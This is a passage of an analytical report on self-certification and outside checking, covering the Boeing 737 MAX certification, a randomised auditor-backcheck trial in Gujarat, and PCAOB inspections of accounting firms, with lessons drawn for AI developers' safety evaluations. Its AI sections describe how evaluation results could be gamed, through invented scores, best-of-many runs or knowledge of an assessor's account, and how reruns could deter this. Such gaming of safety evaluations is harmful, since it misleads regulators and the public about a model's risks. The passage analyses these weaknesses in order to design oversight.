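The assessment relied on pilots to correct a malfunction, and Boeing assumed they would respond within 4 seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in that time, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. A pilot who took 10 seconds would face more than twice that movement. The 4-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know that a fault is coming, and the JATR could find no studies that supported it.

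Boeing also had to show that a "hazardous" MCAS failure had a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million. It multiplied the chance of the failure by 1 in 1,000, a figure for how likely the plane was to be flying in certain conditions:

P(failure) × 1/1,000 ≤ 1/10,000,000, so P(failure) ≤ 1/10,000.

This made the requirement on the system itself a thousand times easier to meet. In the JATR's view, the FAA had written the guidance behind the 1-in-1,000 figure to help choose flight tests, not to support this calculation. An outsider who only checked Boeing's arithmetic would have found nothing wrong.

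The House committee obtained internal documents that show what Boeing's staff knew at each stage.

| Date | Inside Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator takes more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and calls the result "catastrophic" | No evidence that Boeing shared this |
| June 2013 | Staff plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because a "new function" might mean more certification work and training; an authorised representative agrees | No evidence that the representative passed this on |
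| March 2016 | Managers approve the stronger, low-speed version | Hours later, Boeing asks to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual; the FAA officials who agree don't know about the redesign |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, a representative raises concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data | The representative does not report them |
| August 2017 | Boeing finds that a warning of disagreement between the two sensors doesn't work on most of the planes | Boeing does not acknowledge the fault until after the first crash |

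Boeing had briefed some FAA staff on MCAS, but the JATR found that the information was scattered across many documents and went to separate groups, so nobody could easily see how the system had changed. The FAA originally kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself but later delegated it to Boeing. The House committee found no proof that Boeing coordinated the redesign with its request about the manual, although both happened on the same day.

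The committee's report, written by its Democratic staff, describes a culture of concealment at Boeing and an FAA captured by the company. The JATR was more cautious and did not judge whether delegation was a good idea in general. It concluded that extensive delegation is not unsafe in itself if the regulator stays engaged. In this case, it found that the FAA knew too little to judge Boeing's work independently. It believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. Nobody can prove this, but the JATR gives a plausible reason. MCAS used the stabiliser in a way that the regulations were not written to cover, which should have prompted a formal analysis, and that analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the pilot's main control over the nose.

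### Testing the arguments on this case

Boeing's employees knew the product best, but their knowledge did not reach the people who made the decisions. One representative asked in 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could cause trouble, and another concern about faulty data followed in 2016, more than two years before the first crash. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the House committee that when he approved the redesign he didn't know that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

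Outside experts were also scarce. The FAA's 24 engineers could not have repeated the work of 1,500 people. That is a reason to use outsiders only where they matter most, which the FAA's policy already aimed to do. The policy failed because the FAA relied largely on Boeing to tell it which parts were new or dangerous, and Boeing had a financial reason to make MCAS look familiar. According to the JATR, other authorities publish criteria for choosing what the regulator must see, such as a part's novelty and its importance to safety. Such criteria help only if someone outside the company can check whether a part meets them.

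Secrecy is a weaker argument here because the FAA routinely handles confidential designs. Boeing could have shown it the simulator result without revealing anything to a competitor. Confidentiality can justify keeping a document from the public, but it doesn't explain keeping it from the regulator legally responsible for the decision. Boeing told the committee that no rule required it to share the documents, and the 2013 plan mentioned costs, certification and training, not trade secrets.

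Liability and reputation did not prevent the crashes either. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. A crash would cost far more, but it was remote and uncertain. Fear of lawsuits also cannot deter people from a risk they don't recognise. When one engineer asked whether repeated activation of MCAS was a safety issue, a colleague replied that he didn't think so.

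Boeing's penalties before the crashes were small compared with its profits. In a 2015 settlement that resolved 13 enforcement cases and investigations, the company paid $12 million and risked a further $24 million if it broke the terms. Its gross profit in 2018 was nearly $20 billion. In January 2021, after the crashes had killed 346 people, the US Justice Department announced a settlement worth over $2.5 billion.

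The wider safety record gives some support to delegation. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while operating more than 10 million flights a year. According to the inspector general, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018. A system this safe can't be careless throughout, and the MAX case alone doesn't show how often delegation fails. But the record also reflects pilots, maintenance, air traffic control and older designs, and it leaves out the two MAX crashes because they happened abroad. It can't show that delegating 79 of 91 tasks is as safe as delegating 28 of 87.

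The case also reflects poorly on the outside regulator. The House committee describes FAA managers overruling their own specialists in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. More FAA staff would not have helped much if managers were willing to disregard what the staff found.

### What Congress changed, and what it kept

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but addressed several of the failures above. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can act without a command from the pilot. The FAA must approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf, and it assigns these employees advisers from its own staff. A supervisor who interferes with the employees' work faces a civil penalty. Before the FAA delegates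 a decision about a critical design feature, it must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave, which would have covered the 4-second assumption.

The employees still work for the manufacturer. An expert panel required by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced opportunities for retaliation but not eliminated them, particularly in decisions about pay and layoffs. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight. The cause was a manufacturing fault, not a flaw in the certified design, but the accident renewed doubts about how well Boeing policed itself.

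In May 2025 the FAA nevertheless renewed Boeing's authority for three years. It has been more cautious about the separate certificate that each finished plane needs before delivery. It had stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In late September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of them again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks. The FAA can therefore compare Boeing's work with a regular sample of planes that its own staff have inspected.

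### Self-certification at AI developers

AI developers certify themselves more completely than Boeing did. Boeing's representatives applied federal regulations, and the FAA issued the final approval. An AI developer typically writes the safety policy that sets its thresholds, and it makes the final decision even when outsiders contribute tests.

Most such announcements are reassuring. Anthropic published its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* when it released the model in September 2026. A system card is a developer's account of how it tested a model and what it concluded. In this one, Anthropic judged the model safe enough to release under its own policy. That judgement may well be right, but it is weak evidence on its own because Anthropic also wrote the policy and stood to earn money from the release.

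OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), from the same month, reached a less convenient conclusion, naming GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cyber risk, the highest in its safety framework. This had a commercial cost, since only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities, according to Axios in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

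This declaration deserves more trust than a reassuring one, as do the findings that went against the tester's interest in the 2025 exchange with Anthropic. It shows that a developer will sometimes apply its threshold against its own interest. It is weak evidence about cases where a developer announces that a model falls below the threshold, since a company could admit an obvious crossing but still judge a close case in its own favor. The declaration wasn't entirely against OpenAI's interest, either, because calling a model "too capable to release in full" also advertises it. OpenAI still decided for itself which safeguards would make a Critical model safe enough to release.

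### Where the comparison with aircraft breaks down

The biggest difference between aviation and AI is that aviation has settled technical standards. Regulations specify which failures a manufacturer must analyse, how to classify them and how improbable the worst ones must be, so the JATR could object that Boeing's use of the 1-in-1,000 figure departed from normal practice. AI has no agreed limit on the probability that a model helps someone build a weapon, and no accepted method for calculating that probability. An assessor can often show that a developer broke its own rules, but has no industry-wide standard for showing that the rules were too weak.

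An AI developer can also rewrite its own thresholds, whereas Boeing had to ask for exceptions to the FAA's requirements. Boeing argued that a modern crew-alerting system would be too expensive and impractical for the MAX, and the FAA agreed. The exception may have been a mistake, but it left a record of what Boeing had asked for and who had approved it.

Standards can still be wrong, as the 4-second rule was. Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the MAX's certification had complied with the regulations, but the JATR warned that compliance does not ensure safety when complex systems interact in ways the rules did not foresee. AI developers and their assessors would face the same problem if they adopted a common standard too early and stopped looking for risks it did not cover.

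Some of the arguments for self-certification are weaker for AI. Engineers design an aircraft part by part and can usually explain what each part is for. AI developers discover many of a model's abilities by testing it after training, so they probably have less of a knowledge advantage over a skilled outsider. Liability may also give them less reason to be careful. Investigators used flight data to help trace both crashes to MCAS, but they might never discover that a model contributed to a cyberattack or a weapon.

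Attackers make the argument for secrecy stronger for AI, and they also make the risk harder to quantify. Unlike a sensor, a model's safeguards can fail more often once someone learns how to make them fail, because that person can share the method with thousands of others. A failure rate that a developer measured honestly before release could then be badly out of date.

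## Re-measuring factories in Gujarat to check their auditors

An outside auditor improves little on self-certification if the company being checked chooses and pays the auditor. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had hired their own pollution auditors since 1996. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial that changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their readings. The auditors became much more truthful, and the dirtiest factories cut their pollution.

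### Audits that cost less than the measurements

The Gujarat High Court created the audit scheme because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant with a high potential to pollute had to hire a certified audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

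The scheme had strict safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports, and a plant that filed no report risked losing its water and electricity.

In practice nobody trusted the reports. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Plants admitted paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000. At these prices, many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review. Industry then went to court to abolish the scheme, arguing that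 the regulator ignored the results, and lost.

### The new rules

The trial covered all 473 plants eligible for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 stayed under the old ones.

| Part of the reform | New rule | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Each plant had to use the auditor that the researchers assigned to it | Plants could shop around for a lenient auditor |
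| Fixed fee | A central pool paid the auditor 45,000 rupees per plant | Plants could pay for a good result, and low prices didn't cover the measurements |
| Backchecks | Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, unannounced | Auditors could invent readings at little risk |
| Pay for accuracy (2010 only) | The fee varied from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees according to how well the auditor's readings matched the backchecks | Accurate auditors earned no more than inaccurate ones |

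A *backcheck* is a second measurement, made to test whether the first checker reported truthfully. The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, using the same procedures, typically about 10 days after the auditor. They were not competing with the auditors for work, because they were certified to audit a more polluting class of plant.

To score an auditor's accuracy, the researchers took the difference between the auditor's reading and the backcheck reading for each pollutant and divided it by the standard deviation of the backcheck readings, which put all pollutants on one scale. They averaged the scores for water pollutants and for air pollutants separately, then averaged those two results. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average fee at 45,000.

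Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made backchecks at some of the plants under the old rules. Auditors there had no warning, and the results never reached the regulator or affected anyone's pay. These backchecks show how auditors reported when they thought nobody would check.

### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for suspended particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded it, while the backchecks found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

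| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

A cluster of readings just below a limit can appear without anyone lying. Plants may clean up only as much as they must, or a government close to industry may have set the limit at a level most plants could just meet. But then the backchecks would have shown the same cluster, and they didn't. The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did, so some auditors had probably written down a narrow pass without measuring anything, even where an honest reading would have made the plant look better.

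Under the old rules, the backchecks found 56% of readings across all pollutants within the legal limits, while the auditors reported about 85%. The 29-percentage-point gap is the estimated share of false passes. The new rules reduced it by 23 points, or about 80%. Auditors under the old rules also reported pollution levels averaging 0.30 standard deviations below the backchecks, and the new rules removed nearly 70% of that gap. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, as the surplus of narrow passes in the table's second row shows.

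The improvement did not come from more honest firms joining the scheme. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. Over the two years, the same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a pass at plants under the new rules. A stricter comparison, which subtracts the backcheck from each reading, found a difference in the same direction, but that difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.12).

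### Cleaner water at the dirtiest plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Most of the fall was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

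Pollution could fall without many more plants passing because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of punishment if their auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in less than 10% of cases when its own inspectors found a reading up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when the reading was over 10 times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to spend money on cleaning up, even if its auditor reported the true reading.

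The estimate for emissions is less certain than the one for false reports. A few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect from 0.21 to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were genuine because other samples from those plants were also far above average. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought a benefit of $7,300, but call these figures "far from definitive". The trial also lasted only two years, and they acknowledge that the backcheckers might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors.

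### Which parts of the reform mattered

The researchers introduced the first three parts together, and 473 plants were too few to test each part alone. The trial can't show whether random assignment would have worked without backchecks, or how much of the improvement came from moving payment to a central pool. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. For instance, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with backchecks if plants could still choose their auditors. Without backchecks, auditors could collect a higher fee without reporting accurately.

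The accuracy bonus started a year later, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had fallen during 2009, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no similar jump at the other plants. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but something else could have changed at the same time. The evidence for backchecks on their own is weaker. Towards the end of the trial, auditors working under the old rules reported more accurately if one of their plants had recently been backchecked, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

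The trial can rule out that auditors told the truth simply because they had more money. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules had the extra income whichever plant they audited, but they still reported differently at the two groups of plants.

Credit ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, offer some evidence on whether ratings depend on who pays for them. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. A conflict of interest would produce this pattern, but a comparison of two agencies can't isolate the effect of payment as cleanly as an experiment could.

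### Why twice as many inspections achieved little

The same economists ran a second experiment in Gujarat alongside the first. Instead of reforming the private auditors, they doubled the rate at which the regulator's own staff inspected some of the plants, and assigned the extra inspections at random. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, report that these plants complied only slightly more than the others. (The emissions results from the audit trial leave out plants that received the extra inspections.)

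The researchers attribute the weak effect to poor targeting. When the regulator chose where to go, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year but might inspect those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Inspectors found fewer extreme violators on the extra random visits than on visits the regulator chose, and only extreme violators faced a serious risk of closure. In simulations based on the experiment, inspections the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That ratio depends on the researchers' model of how the regulator picks its targets.

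Random selection suited the backchecks better because a backcheck is meant to make every auditor expect to be caught, which works only if auditors can't tell which readings the colleges will measure again. Inspections, by contrast, are meant to find the worst plants, and the regulator already had some idea which those were. The inspection study also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions, which fits the results of the audit trial.

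### When misreporting stops paying

A simple calculation shows how often a backchecker needs to check, and how large the penalty must be. Suppose someone gains g by misreporting. A backcheck happens with probability q, detects the false report with probability d, and leads to a penalty F. The expected value of misreporting is then

g − q × d × F,

while honest reporting brings neither the gain nor the penalty. Misreporting does not pay, on average, when

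q × d × F > g, or equivalently F / g > 1 / (q × d).

| Chance of a backcheck (q) | Penalty needed if d = 0.8 | Penalty needed if d = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 62.5 times the gain | 125 times |
| 20% | 6.25 times | 12.5 times |
| 100% | 1.25 times | 2.5 times |

The condition assumes that people know these odds, care only about the average outcome and keep the gain even if caught. If they have to give the gain back when caught, the penalty can be smaller by that amount.

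In Gujarat, the chance q that any one reading would be backchecked was 20%, but an auditor's pay depended on its overall accuracy. An audit team could audit up to 15 plants a year. If each plant had an independent 20% chance of a backcheck, a team that lied at all 15 would have only about a 3.5% chance (0.8¹⁵) of escaping every check.

The bonus alone was probably too small to make accurate auditing more profitable than inventing results. Duflo and colleagues estimate that travelling to a plant and measuring properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees, roughly what it could save by inventing the results. The most it could lose in pay was 17,500 rupees. Fear of losing its certificate or future assignments may also have encouraged accurate reporting. Auditors under the new rules were already reporting higher pollution in 2009, before the trial set any penalty for inaccuracy.

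Doubling q, d or F has the same effect in the formula, but in practice one may be easier to raise than another. Baris, Gupta and Araral (2025), in *Discretionary Enforcement and Strategic Compliance*, conclude that better inspections deter more than frequent ones or larger fines when regulators have limited capacity and firms can game the detection methods. The condition is consistent with this in the extreme case where a firm has found a trick that inspections never detect, because d is then zero and no number of inspections or size of fine will deter the firm.

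### The proposal to rerun 2% of AI evaluations

Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, propose a similar safeguard for AI. Organisations would submit their test scores with the settings, error margins and random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in a test, so others can repeat it). Independent evaluators would review each submission and rerun a 2% sample. If a rerun differed from the submitted results by more than the stated error margin, the discrepancy would be flagged for the parties to resolve, and a governance body would settle any dispute.

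If every submission had the same 2% chance of a rerun and a rerun detected 80% of false reports, q × d would be 0.016, and the penalty would have to exceed 62.5 times the gain. If a false score let a company release a model early and earn an extra $100 million, the penalty would have to exceed $6.25 billion. The safeguards that Raza and colleagues list do not include a penalty, although a public record of a failed rerun could damage a company's reputation.

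To choose the 2%, the proposal would first take at least one submission from every organisation in each cycle, then favour scores close to the framework's safety cut-offs. For example, an AI agent, which can take actions as well as answer questions, gets the lowest safety grade and a warning that it is unsuitable for deployment if at least 20% of its actions are unsafe. A reported rate of 19% would therefore be more likely to prompt a rerun than one far from the cut-off.

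Covering every organisation helps most when each submits only a few results. If a company submits five and the evaluator reruns one at random, q is 20% and the required penalty falls to 6.25 times the gain. But a 2% sample is too small to cover every organisation this way. Ten companies with five submissions each would produce 50 submissions, and 2% of 50 is one rerun. To cover every organisation within the 2%, the average organisation would have to submit at least 50 results per cycle, and at exactly 50 there would be no reruns left for borderline scores. In a field with few developers, the evaluator would have to rerun more than 2% of submissions to guarantee coverage.

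Favouring borderline scores makes sense given where Gujarat's auditors put their false readings, but it also gives a dishonest company a reason to report a more comfortable score. Suppose ten organisations submit 100 results each, and 50 of the 1,000 results are borderline. The evaluator has 20 reruns and uses ten on one random result from each organisation and ten on borderline scores. Each borderline score then has about a 21% chance of a rerun, and each of the others has a 1% chance. With d still at 0.8, the penalty needed to deter a false score is about 6 times the gain if the score is borderline and 125 times if it is comfortable. A company willing to invent a 19% rate of unsafe actions would be less likely to be caught if it invented 10% instead. The evaluator can reduce this advantage by choosing more of the reruns at random.

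The value of d depends on how the developer misled people. A rerun should usually expose an invented score. It would be less likely to catch a developer that submitted only the best of many runs, because repeating the test with the submitted seed could reproduce the same lucky result. The evaluator could use new seeds instead, but then some honest developers would fail by chance.

If both the prompts and the seeds were new, the rerun of an honestly reported score would fall outside the usual 95% interval about 17% of the time, since both runs vary. A penalty for every failed rerun would then fall on honest companies too. If a is the rate of such false alarms, the condition becomes

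q × (d − a) × F > g,

and with a at 0.17 the penalty at a 2% rerun rate rises from 62.5 to about 79 times the gain. An evaluator who wants to punish companies harshly should therefore repeat a failed test with many more prompts before concluding that anyone cheated.

Raza and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards reduce but don't eliminate the conflict of interest in self-evaluation, since the reruns cover only a sample. They also say that nobody has yet validated the framework in practice.

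### Applying the trial's lessons to AI

Gujarat's backchecks tested the auditors, whereas the proposed reruns would test whoever submitted the score, often the developer itself. A smaller penalty may be enough to deter an outside assessor, who usually has less to gain from a false report. Suppose a developer would earn $100 million from a favourable result and an assessor would keep a $1 million contract by supplying one. With a backcheck on every result and d at 0.8, deterring the assessor would take a penalty above $1.25 million, compared with $125 million for the developer. The developer could still offer the assessor a larger reward, which is why the Gujarat reform also stopped plants from choosing and paying their auditors.

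Random assignment is harder with few companies and few qualified assessors. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms, and an auditor that displeased one plant could work for many others. An AI assessor might have only a handful of possible clients, so even a randomly assigned one might hesitate to offend a company it will assess again. New assessors also need time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where auditors need time to learn about each client, as in financial auditing. They also cite Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein (1997) as suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, which is a reason not to make assignments too long.

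However, backchecks are easier when there are few companies. Nobody could afford to re-measure everything at the roughly 20,000 plants that Gujarat's regulator oversees, but a few well-funded assessors could rerun the decisive safety tests for every new model from the largest AI developers. This would raise q to 100% for the claims that matter most.

A more serious obstacle is that AI assessors have no agreed instrument. Gujarat's auditors and backcheckers could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment, so a large gap between their readings was hard to explain away. Two AI assessors may use different prompts, graders and harnesses, and either can blame a gap on the method. A backcheck of an AI assessor should therefore start by repeating its test on the same version of the model, with the same prompts and grading rules. This would show whether the assessor reported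 its results truthfully, but not whether the test measured danger well. Gujarat's instruments also did not rule out every trick, because plants knew when the auditors were coming and could run cleaner that day. An AI developer may likewise know which account an assessor is using.

AI also lacks a regulator like Gujarat's, which ordered utilities to cut off about 10% of the trial's plants in the year before the trial began. Honest audits changed emissions only at the plants most likely to face such penalties. An AI developer that can ignore a bad result is more like a plant just over the limit, and backchecks alone may give it little reason to make its models safer. Backchecks could still help customers, investors and governments decide which assessors to believe.

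## Financial audits and the body that inspects auditors

The Gujarat backchecks lasted two years, but American financial auditors have faced a permanent version since 2003. Companies that sell shares to the American public must publish yearly accounts, and an outside accounting firm must give an opinion on whether they are fair. A second body examines a selection of the accounting firms' audits. Congress created this body after the energy company Enron collapsed and it emerged that its auditor had approved misleading accounts for years.

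### How Andersen came to depend on Enron

In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million, and it went bankrupt the next month. It had kept debts and losses off its books by moving them into partnerships. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, audited Enron. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work.

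Andersen's staff had noticed problems at Enron. In February 2001 senior partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and decided to keep it. A record of the meeting mentions that Enron's fees might reach $100 million a year. When Carl Bass, one of the firm's accounting specialists, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. Boeing's chief project engineer said he never heard the warnings about MCAS, but Andersen's partners knew of the doubts about Enron and risked losing a large client.

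Enron supplied less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so concern for its reputation should have restrained the firm. But Enron was the Houston office's largest client, and the partners who ran the audit had more to lose from a dispute with Enron than the firm did. An assessor can therefore be financially independent as an organisation while the people who do the work depend on the client.

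The large audit firms already reviewed one another. Around the time of Enron's bankruptcy, Deloitte & Touche gave Andersen's quality controls a clean report. The firms had the same reason to be lenient with each other as OpenAI and Anthropic had when they tested each other's models in 2025.

Andersen's staff also shredded Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen stopped auditing public companies, and large companies have had four big auditors to choose from since then. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

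### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It required the partner in charge of an audit to be replaced after five years. It also had a committee of independent directors choose the auditor, instead of the executives who prepare the accounts. But the audited company still pays the auditor. Congress did not adopt random assignment or a central pool of fees, both of which Gujarat's reformers combined with backchecks.

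Congress relied more on a new inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). This non-profit corporation writes auditing standards, inspects accounting firms and can punish them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, appoints the board's five members and approves its budget. The board's money comes mainly from a fee on listed companies and brokers. An accounting firm therefore can't choose its inspector or stop paying it.

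### One inspection from start to finish

Firms that audit more than 100 listed companies face an inspection every year, and smaller firms at least every three years. In 2025 the inspectors visited 143 firms and examined parts of 780 audits (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*).

The inspectors first choose which audits to examine, and the accounting firm has no say in the selection. According to PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), about three-quarters of the audits they examine at annually inspected firms are chosen for their risk, such as the audit of a bank with assets that are hard to value. They choose another 16% to 21% at random, and a special team picks the rest to study particular topics.

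Within each audit, the inspectors focus on a few areas, usually difficult ones such as revenue, but sometimes a routine one that the firm would not expect. They read the *working papers*, which record what the auditor tested and concluded, and interview the staff who did the work. They do this after the firm has signed its opinion, usually within seven months. Firms used to have 45 days after issuing an opinion to complete their papers, but the PCAOB has cut this to 14 days, partly to leave less time for improper changes.

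The inspectors normally review the auditor's papers to judge whether they contain enough evidence for the opinion, and don't audit the company again. For example, a builder may record revenue from a long contract according to how much of the work it has finished. If the auditor never tested the estimates behind the revenue figure, the inspectors can object without knowing whether the figure is wrong.

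The inspectors discuss a possible fault with the firm. If they still think it is a fault, they send a written "comment form", and the firm can reply. The firm then receives a draft of the full report and has 30 days to challenge it before the board. After the board approves the final version, the firm has another 30 days to ask the SEC to review it.

| Part of the report | What it covers | Published? |
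|---|---|---|
| I.A | Audits where the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence | Yes, but without the client's name |
| I.B | Other breaches of the PCAOB's standards or rules | Yes |
| I.C | Possible breaches of the rules on independence | Yes |
| II | Weaknesses in the firm's own quality control | Only if the firm fails to fix them within 12 months |

The *deficiency rate* reported in the press is the share of inspected audits that appear in Part I.A. After such a finding, the auditor often does more work, which may confirm the original opinion or uncover a serious error in the accounts. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, notes in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that only one of the 312 audits the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. That is reassuring, but the figure excludes errors that nobody found.

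The secrecy of Part II gives firms a reason to fix their weaknesses quickly. In 2024 the board ruled on 101 firms' efforts and found that about a third had failed to fix at least one problem. But a company choosing an auditor can't see the weaknesses that firms fixed, or those still within the 12-month deadline. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*, found little sign that companies used the PCAOB's reports to judge the quality of audit firms.

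Serious misconduct can lead to a separate disciplinary case, in which the board can fine auditors, bar individuals or cancel a firm's registration. The board imposed $17.6 million in penalties for auditing misconduct in 2025, half as much as the year before, according to JD Supra's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity 2025 Year in Review* puts the penalties under Erica Williams, who chaired the board from January 2022 to July 2025, at $83 million, or 76% of all such penalties in the board's history. The all-time total is only about $109 million, roughly twice what Enron paid Andersen in one year. Cancelling a large firm's registration would be a much harsher penalty, but it would leave big companies with only three major auditors, which makes the threat hard to carry out.

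### Why 23% is not the failure rate of American audits

Deficiency rates have fallen sharply. The 2023 figures below come from the PCAOB and the later ones from Jha.

| Accounting firms inspected | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46% | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC), American firms | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Other American firms with more than 100 listed clients, outside the global networks | 53% | 52% | 18% |
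| Smaller American firms outside the global networks | 65% | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of the global networks | 35% | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 81% | 76% | 58% |

These rates describe the audits that inspectors chose, and most of those looked risky. Suppose a firm carries out 1,000 audits. Of these, 200 are risky and 37% of them are deficient, while 15% of the other 800 are. The firm's true rate is

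0.2 × 37% + 0.8 × 15% = 19.4%.

If inspectors examine 50 risky audits and 14 chosen at random from all 1,000, they can expect to find about 21 deficient audits, or 33%. If they examine 30 risky audits and 34 random ones the next year, the expected rate falls to 28%, even though no audit has improved.

The overall figure also combines very different firms. The Big Four audit companies that make up about 80% of the stock market's value, but the many small firms with high rates raise the average. Inspectors can also miss faults because they read only parts of each audit. In a report on EY's firm in Panama, the PCAOB (2026) warns that its selection isn't necessarily a representative sample of a firm's work.

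Results for randomly chosen audits are more useful for estimating a general rate. In 2024 the PCAOB expected to put 19% of them in Part I.A, compared with 37% of those it had picked for risk. A year earlier the rates were nearly equal, at 39% and 40%. The random group is small, so its rates are imprecise, and even random selection doesn't correct for the mix of firms or the areas that inspectors skip.

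### Better auditors or gentler inspectors

In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), former PCAOB lawyer George Kramer questions the Big Four's improvement. EY's deficiency rate fell from 28% to 5% in a year, and the latest inspection covered 64 audits. He calculates that a fall that large would happen by chance about once in 6,000 times. His calculation assumes the audits were selected at random, so it can't rule out a change in how inspectors chose them.

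Kramer suspects that the board, or possibly the SEC, removed findings after the firms complained, but he admits that this is speculative because the law keeps the drafts and the firms' objections secret. The board dated all four firms' reports the same day in 2025, but in 2026 it dated EY's two months after the first two. Alongside the 2025 reports, it also published a study explaining the improvement, but it did not do so in August 2026. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, and his chief of staff both used to work at EY, and Kramer could not establish whether they had stayed out of any decision about the firm.

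The rate at the mid-sized American firms fell even further, from 52% to 18%. These firms have less political influence than the Big Four, so the drop is some evidence against special treatment of the Big Four. American firms may also have improved, since the PCAOB had already credited more training, closer supervision and more in-person work for the better results of 2024. But the foreign members of the global networks did slightly worse in 2025, and Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that an international survey of audit regulators also found a small increase in audits with problems. Either real improvement among American firms or more lenient inspection of them could explain this pattern. Logothetis said in October 2026 that the PCAOB was still working to identify the causes.

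### Studies of inspected and uninspected auditors

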